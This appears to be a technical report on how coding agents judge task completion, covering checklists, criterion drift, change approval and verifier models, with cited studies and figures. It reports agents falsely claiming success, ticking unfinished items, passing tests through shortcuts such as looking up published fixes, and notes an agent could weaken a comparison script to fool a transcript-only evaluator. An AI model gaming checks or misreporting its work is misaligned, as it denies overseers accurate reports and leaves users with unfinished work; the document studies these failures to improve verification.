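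*StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) had agents record their current problem, findings and unfinished work outside the conversation. The share of refactoring chains they fully completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, and accuracy on checks for leftover work rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. (The first two percentages would fit five and six chains out of 17, which would mean a gain of one chain.) On a set of linked bug fixes, the agents fixed 39.5% of bugs, up from 35.1%, but broke more tests that had previously passed. StateHarness also searched for code that a change might affect and reviewed the history for overlooked evidence, so these results don't show how much the list of unfinished work contributed.

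The results suggest that lists help most when an agent would otherwise forget part of the task or misjudge how much remains. They don't suggest that lists help strong models much on ordinary tasks.

### Ticking without checking

In Anthropic's procedure, the agent that built a feature also decided whether to mark it as passing, so those marks were only as reliable as the agent's own tests.

Even a small share of false ticks adds up on a long list. If an agent ticks off 200 features and 95% of those ticks are correct, about ten unfinished features will count as done.

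An item wrongly ticked as done can also spoil later items. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that completed most requests individually completed only about half of the chains. When their code had passed an outside check, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so the losses came mainly from unnoticed errors. Agents that reviewed the work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Agents recovered part of the loss when an outside message told them the work was wrong, but not when they started fresh without that message. A new session that rereads the list is therefore unlikely to correct it without new evidence.

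In *My AI agent didn't do anything*, a developer describes a simpler case in which an agent resumed an interrupted task, relied on a half-finished to-do list and declared success, although the branch that should have contained its work was empty. The developer changed the instructions so that the agent compares the list with the code before it continues.

The best protection is to let the harness tick every item that a program can test. For the remaining items, the agent should attach its evidence, much as Liu required a certificate with receipts before an agent could finish. Liu's gate allowed no premature stops in 18 runs on three kinds of fault not used to develop it, compared with six in 18 under the existing controller. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends replacing a simple tick with a record of the standard, the evidence, who verified it, who can sign it off and what risk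 remains.

A person can then check a sample. If four of the migration agent's 40 ticks are false, a thorough check of ten chosen at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of them. Samples from several migrations could also reveal drift. If the agent worked through the endpoints in random order and its late ticks were false much more often than its early ones, it had probably begun to accept weaker evidence, unless its earlier mistakes had made the later endpoints harder.

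### Who writes the list

An agent that writes its own list can leave the same requirement out of both the list and the work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how lists written by models go wrong, using the example of a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A good list has one item for each of the three conditions. A bad one might include whether the answer is engaging, which nobody requested, or combine Paris and the bullet points in one item and omit the ban on "travel".

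A checklist with too few items can hide unfinished work, because a single item such as "migrate the endpoints" doesn't show that nine endpoints are still missing. A checklist with too many items takes time to maintain, and an agent can complete them all without producing a service that works as a whole.

A checklist isn't necessarily better because a person wrote it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a language model's grading, and that even unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people wrote. The study was about graders, not agents deciding when to stop, but an irrelevant item could mislead both.

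A detailed list can also lock in mistakes. In the talk by Anthropic's employees, one speaker said the earlier initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The list should therefore describe results the user can observe and leave the method open wherever possible.

For the migration, a program could create the 40 endpoint items from the old service's list of addresses. An agent could draft the items about documentation, monitoring and notices to other teams. Someone at the company should check for omissions before the work starts, because once the agent is ticking off items, nothing will remind anyone of a missing requirement.

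### Criteria that emerge during the work

The strongest argument against fixing a list in advance is that people often can't. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners to devise automatic checks for a language model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade outputs as good or bad, and see how well the checks matched their grades.

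Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items were.

Another participant noticed that some outputs dropped only the hashtag symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". The instructions had banned hashtags, and the participant was no longer sure whether that ban covered the name. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

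The hashtag case is a better reason to revise a list than the proper-noun case, because it exposed an ambiguity in the original rule. The proper-noun rule was clear, and the participants relaxed it to fit what the model produced. They could do so because the criteria were theirs. But if a migration agent found that many endpoints returned slightly wrong dates and decided that getting most dates right was enough, that would be criterion drift.

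The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often people's criteria change or whether the changes would stop with more practice. It is still good evidence that a frozen list can preserve a user's first guess instead of what the user wants. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A company could similarly migrate two or three varied endpoints and review them before settling the list for the rest.

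### Changing the list openly

Some discoveries will still come later, so the agent needs a way to propose changes without making them itself. Suppose it finds at endpoint 22 that nobody has called three of the endpoints for two years. It could add a request to a separate file:

- the current items, "migrate endpoints 17, 29 and 33"
- the proposed change, to retire them instead
- the reason, with the access logs that support it
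- the effect, which is that 37 endpoints would count as a complete migration

The list would stay the same until someone at the company approved the request. Meanwhile, the agent would continue with the other endpoints. If it finished those before anyone replied, it could migrate the three as originally instructed, or stop and report that it had migrated 37 and that three were awaiting a decision, depending on what the company had told it to do.

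New requirements need approval too, because an agent that can add them whenever it likes can keep itself working indefinitely.

An approved change should apply to finished items as well as future ones. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. If the company decides at endpoint 22 that timestamp differences don't matter, the harness should rerun the first 21 comparisons under the new rule so that every tick on the final list means the same thing.

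The approver has to be outside the run and able to refuse. Another copy of the model may approve nearly anything if it sees only the agent's explanation. A person who receives 50 requests an hour may stop reading them. To keep the number of requests down, the company can send a person only the changes that remove an item, weaken a check or add substantial work, and let a program accept minor corrections, such as fixing a misspelled address.

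The requests would also help to distinguish drift from legitimate revision. One would expect an agent that is learning about the task to request both stricter and weaker checks, and to cite new facts when it does. If nearly all of its requests after endpoint 30 are for weaker checks, and it cites nothing that it didn't know at endpoint 5, its standard is probably slipping, even if the approver has refused every request.

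## Trials of separate verifier models

A program can't judge whether a migration guide is clear, and a person may not have time to review the work every time an agent tries to stop. A verifier model can do some of this checking. The verifier, which is a separate model or a separate call to the same model, receives the completion condition and some evidence about the work. If it judges that the condition holds, the harness ends the run. Otherwise, the harness passes the verifier's reasons to the agent, which keeps working.

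Some verifiers read only the transcript, the written record of the run, so they depend on what the working agent checked and printed. Others can open files, run commands or click through the finished product. These verifiers can find faults that the agent never looked for, but they cost more and take longer.

### Claude Code's /goal command

Claude Code has a built-in verifier that reads only the transcript. The user types /goal followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the agent starts work. Each time the agent finishes responding, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the default model on Anthropic's own service is Haiku, the company's smallest model line.

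The evaluator returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. After "not yet met", the agent continues and uses the reason as guidance. The other two verdicts clear the goal. The harness postpones the check while a background job is running and returns control to the user if the agent goes several turns without calling a tool.

The evaluator can't run commands, read files or call tools, so Anthropic advises users to write a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate. The condition should name a measurable result, the check that proves it, and anything that must not change while the agent works.

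In the endpoint migration, "all 40 endpoints are migrated" would be a weak condition because the evaluator might accept the agent's word for it. A better condition would require the comparison script to print "40 of 40" with the old framework switched off, and Git to show no uncommitted changes. But the agent could still meet both requirements by weakening the script and committing the change, and the evaluator couldn't open the script to check.

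The harness sends the user's exact condition to the evaluator every time, so compaction doesn't change its wording, just as it doesn't change a checklist stored in a file. The evaluator still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

For conditions that depend on the state of the code, Anthropic offers an experimental alternative in which the verifier can read files and use tools for up to 50 turns. Codex has a /goal command too, but OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes no separate evaluator. Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", so the agent doing the work apparently also decides whether it is finished.

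### How well judges detect false success

Anthropic's documentation gives no error rates for the /goal evaluator, but Advani (2026) tested similar judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The study used 9,876 runs by eight model families on the customer-support benchmark τ²-bench. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, without admitting any failure.

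False successes made up 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. They accounted for 45% of failures on airline tasks, about 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer in telecom can check the result independently, which may have exposed false claims, but one domain isn't enough evidence to establish that. The proportion of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

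On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failures where they gave a status. That figure covers only two agent designs running old models.

The τ²-bench labels came from phrases such as "has been processed". A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. But a run could count as a false success if the agent truthfully reported one completed refund and the run failed for another reason, so the false-success rates may be somewhat too high.

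Five models then judged whether the agent had completed the task in 295 selected runs. The table shows their AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Full transcript and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |
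| Full transcript and checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Full transcript, judged turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| No agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |

No judge did well under any prompt. Sonnet scored 0.640 without the task specification and 0.632 with it, from which Advani concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it. But the prompt that produced the 0.640 also removed the closing message. When Sonnet saw the full transcript, adding the specification raised its score from 0.576 to 0.632, so the specification may have helped a little.

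Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. They rated runs as more complete when the agent ended by claiming completion than when it ended by admitting failure, regardless of what had happened. But wording can't be the whole explanation, since most scores stayed near 0.5 even without the agent's messages.

The AppWorld result is weaker evidence against judges than it looks. The judges were scored on how well they separated runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure, and the best scored 0.54. But the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, which it hadn't in either group, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

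Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the transcripts. It scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, well above any judge. According to the paper, flagging 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. That comparison isn't fair, because the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's. If half of the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most a fifth of the false successes. The classifier also needs labelled examples of the same kind of work, since its score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

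All five judges are now well out of date, but other trials had similar results. The critic that Liu compared with evidence certificates accepted most faulty endings, and other judges often passed failed browsing runs when they had only a recording.

### When the verifier sees the agent's conclusion

A verifier may repeat the agent's conclusion instead of checking it. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this on a related task, finding where a fault had entered a process. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, with a fault planted at one of the first five. Any agent that raised an alarm described what it had observed and named the step it suspected. An auditor model then read the reports and chose the step it judged to be the source of the fault.

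In 95% of cases, the auditor chose a step that at least one agent had suspected. Arslan tested whether the stated suspicions caused this by deleting only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports.

The deletion raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when none of the agents had suspected the right step, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when one of them had. Wrong suspicions also misled stronger auditors. On reports from the same agents, the deletion raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a simulated software-delivery process, the deletion raised accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% when the agents were wrong and did not measurably lower it when they were right.

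Whether to hide the conclusion therefore depends on how often it is wrong. If p is that probability, the average effect of hiding it is

Δ = p · Δ(wrong) + (1 − p) · Δ(right)

In the supply-chain figures, hiding the conclusion raises the score by 41.2 points when the conclusion is wrong and lowers it by 14.7 points when it is right, so hiding it helps on average if the conclusion is wrong more than about 26% of the time.

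That threshold won't carry over to stopping decisions, but a company could run the same experiment. It could give a verifier the evidence from finished and unfinished migrations, with and without the agent's statement that all 40 endpoints are done, and compare the error rates.

Anthropic recommends a reviewer that sees only the code changes and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the changes. The /goal evaluator lacks that protection because it receives the whole conversation, including the agent's claims. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that an agent that tries to fix them all will add unnecessary code and tests. If an agent needed such a reviewer's approval to finish, it would stop later than it should.

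### Evaluators that operate the product

The evaluator in Anthropic's application-building harness, which also negotiated the definition of done, clicked through the running program using Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. It tested the server and database too. It graded each block of work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Work that fell below a fixed threshold on any of the four was sent back.

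In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. An engineer at Anthropic read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

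This evaluator had the evidence and still passed the work, so access to the product isn't enough. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the agent critical of its own work. It didn't publish approval rates from before and after tuning the evaluator, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports similar faults and gives figures for the tuning. The team built an agent that scored whole programs against their specifications, and compared its scores with the results of the original projects' tests. The validation set had 104 tasks, with up to four versions of each program.

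At first, the evaluator often read the code without running it. When told to run tests, it mostly tested single functions and could miss that the program as a whole was broken. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter because the program's behaviour was acceptable.

The verifier picked the best version on 57.9% of tasks with the first revision of the prompt and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth revision with more rules and a long list of prohibited commands lowered the figure to 59.6%. Picking the best of four programs is also easier than deciding whether one is finished, because the best of the four may still be incomplete.

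### Outside messages and a model's own review

*Built on Broken Assumptions* tested both model reviewers and messages based on hidden tests. To test the reviewers, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired every one with a correct implementation from the same model. All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one.

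The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer scored above 0.15 on J, the measure of verifier quality. The test was hard because every wrong implementation was one its author had already submitted as finished.

In the other experiment, an agent that failed the hidden tests received the message "verification failed" and had one chance to repair its work. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, this raised the average share of completed 20-request chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across models, and three of the ten gains were within the margin of error. The repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

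GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one rejection that gave no details, and 54% to 59% after up to eight, with little gain after the fourth. A single rejection that named the failing tests worked about as well as three that gave no details.

A verifier model would probably recover much less than those eight points, because it would miss some wrong submissions and send the message after some correct ones. The lenient reviewers would have sent it after only 5% to 23% of wrong submissions, and the strict ones would have sent it after about half of the correct submissions. The researchers tested the effect of such false alarms by rejecting correct work at random. About 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing, but the damage accumulated over 20 requests, and rejecting half of all correct submissions lost most of the gain.

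A simpler approach is to have the working agent audit itself. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a patch, the agent made up to three audit passes, in which it could read the code, run tests and revise its work.

Between 78% and 85% of the audit passes changed no code. With the audits, the agent resolved 36.8% of the issues and took 1,029 steps per resolved issue, compared with 37.8% and 219 steps for a single attempt with no audit. Nearly two thirds of the issues remained unresolved, so probably more than half of the passes that changed nothing accepted an incorrect patch.

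The same model did better under another procedure, in which the harness ran the agent's test with and without the patch and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. Combined with a search over several possible repairs, the model resolved 52.8% of the issues with this check and 47.4% without it.

Mohsin and colleagues also trained the model to write tests that expose wrong repairs. The share of wrong repairs that passed its tests fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the share of correct repairs that passed rose from 72% to 80%, so J rose from 0.45 to 0.67. The trained model still accepted 26% of wrong repairs written by independent systems. The model was small by current standards, but the results suggest that a verifier benefits more from a test that separates correct work from wrong work than from reviewing the same work again.

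### Whether verifiers must change as agents improve

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can stay effective as agents become more capable. A verifier measures only part of what the user wants, and training an agent to satisfy it also rewards the agent for exploiting whatever the verifier misses.

The team tested this in reinforcement learning, with passing tests as the reward. Across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of the trained model's attempts passed the tests but showed a suspect shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalised these shortcuts, and kept adding new ones to its list. The share of attempts that passed with a suspect shortcut fell to 0.6%, while the share that passed with no detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

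This is good evidence that monitoring helps, but weaker evidence that the monitor had to keep changing, because the comparison was with no monitor. A monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well. The monitor also supplied the scores, so any shortcut missing from its list would have counted as a legitimate pass.

An agent usually puts less pressure on a verifier during a single run than it would if it were being trained against that verifier. But it can still learn from each rejection, and it may find a change, or just a more convincing report, that passes the verifier without finishing the work.

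Better agents can also make a verifier less necessary. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that its evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do reliably, but still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

A company should therefore retest its verifier on finished and unfinished migrations whenever it changes either model. The completion condition can stay the same. A new verifier that detects broken endpoints better is applying the same standard more accurately, but the standard has changed if the verifier accepts 38 endpoints out of 40 as a finished migration.

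### Whether the verifier's own standard drifts

None of these studies tested whether a verifier becomes more lenient or stricter after repeatedly refusing to let the same agent stop. The hidden tests in *Built on Broken Assumptions* applied a fixed standard, and Advani's judges assessed finished runs, not successive attempts to stop.

The closest evidence on drift is a remark from Anthropic about an evaluator that graded website designs over 5 to 15 rounds. Anthropic said that giving the evaluator examples with detailed scores "reduced score drift across iterations", but it didn't measure the drift or give its direction. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the designs were changing too, so the rise could reflect better work, softer grading or both. The engineer sometimes preferred a design from a middle round to the last one.

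Starting a new call for each verdict, as /goal does, offers only partial protection. The evaluator keeps no private memory of its earlier verdicts, but the conversation it reads gets longer and may accumulate claims that the work is complete.

A verifier can seem to become more lenient even when its standard hasn't changed, because at a constant error rate the chance of at least one error grows with repeated verdicts, just as it does with an agent's steps. If a verifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting an unfinished migration at each attempt, it will accept at least one of ten attempts about 65% of the time. A log of nine refusals followed by an approval would look as if its standard had loosened.

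The test for drift in an agent would also work for a verifier. An experimenter could save a migration with 37 working endpoints and measure whether the verifier accepts it more often after eight refusals than after one. Between the first refusal and the last, the verifier would see only its own refusals and repeated claims that the migration is complete.
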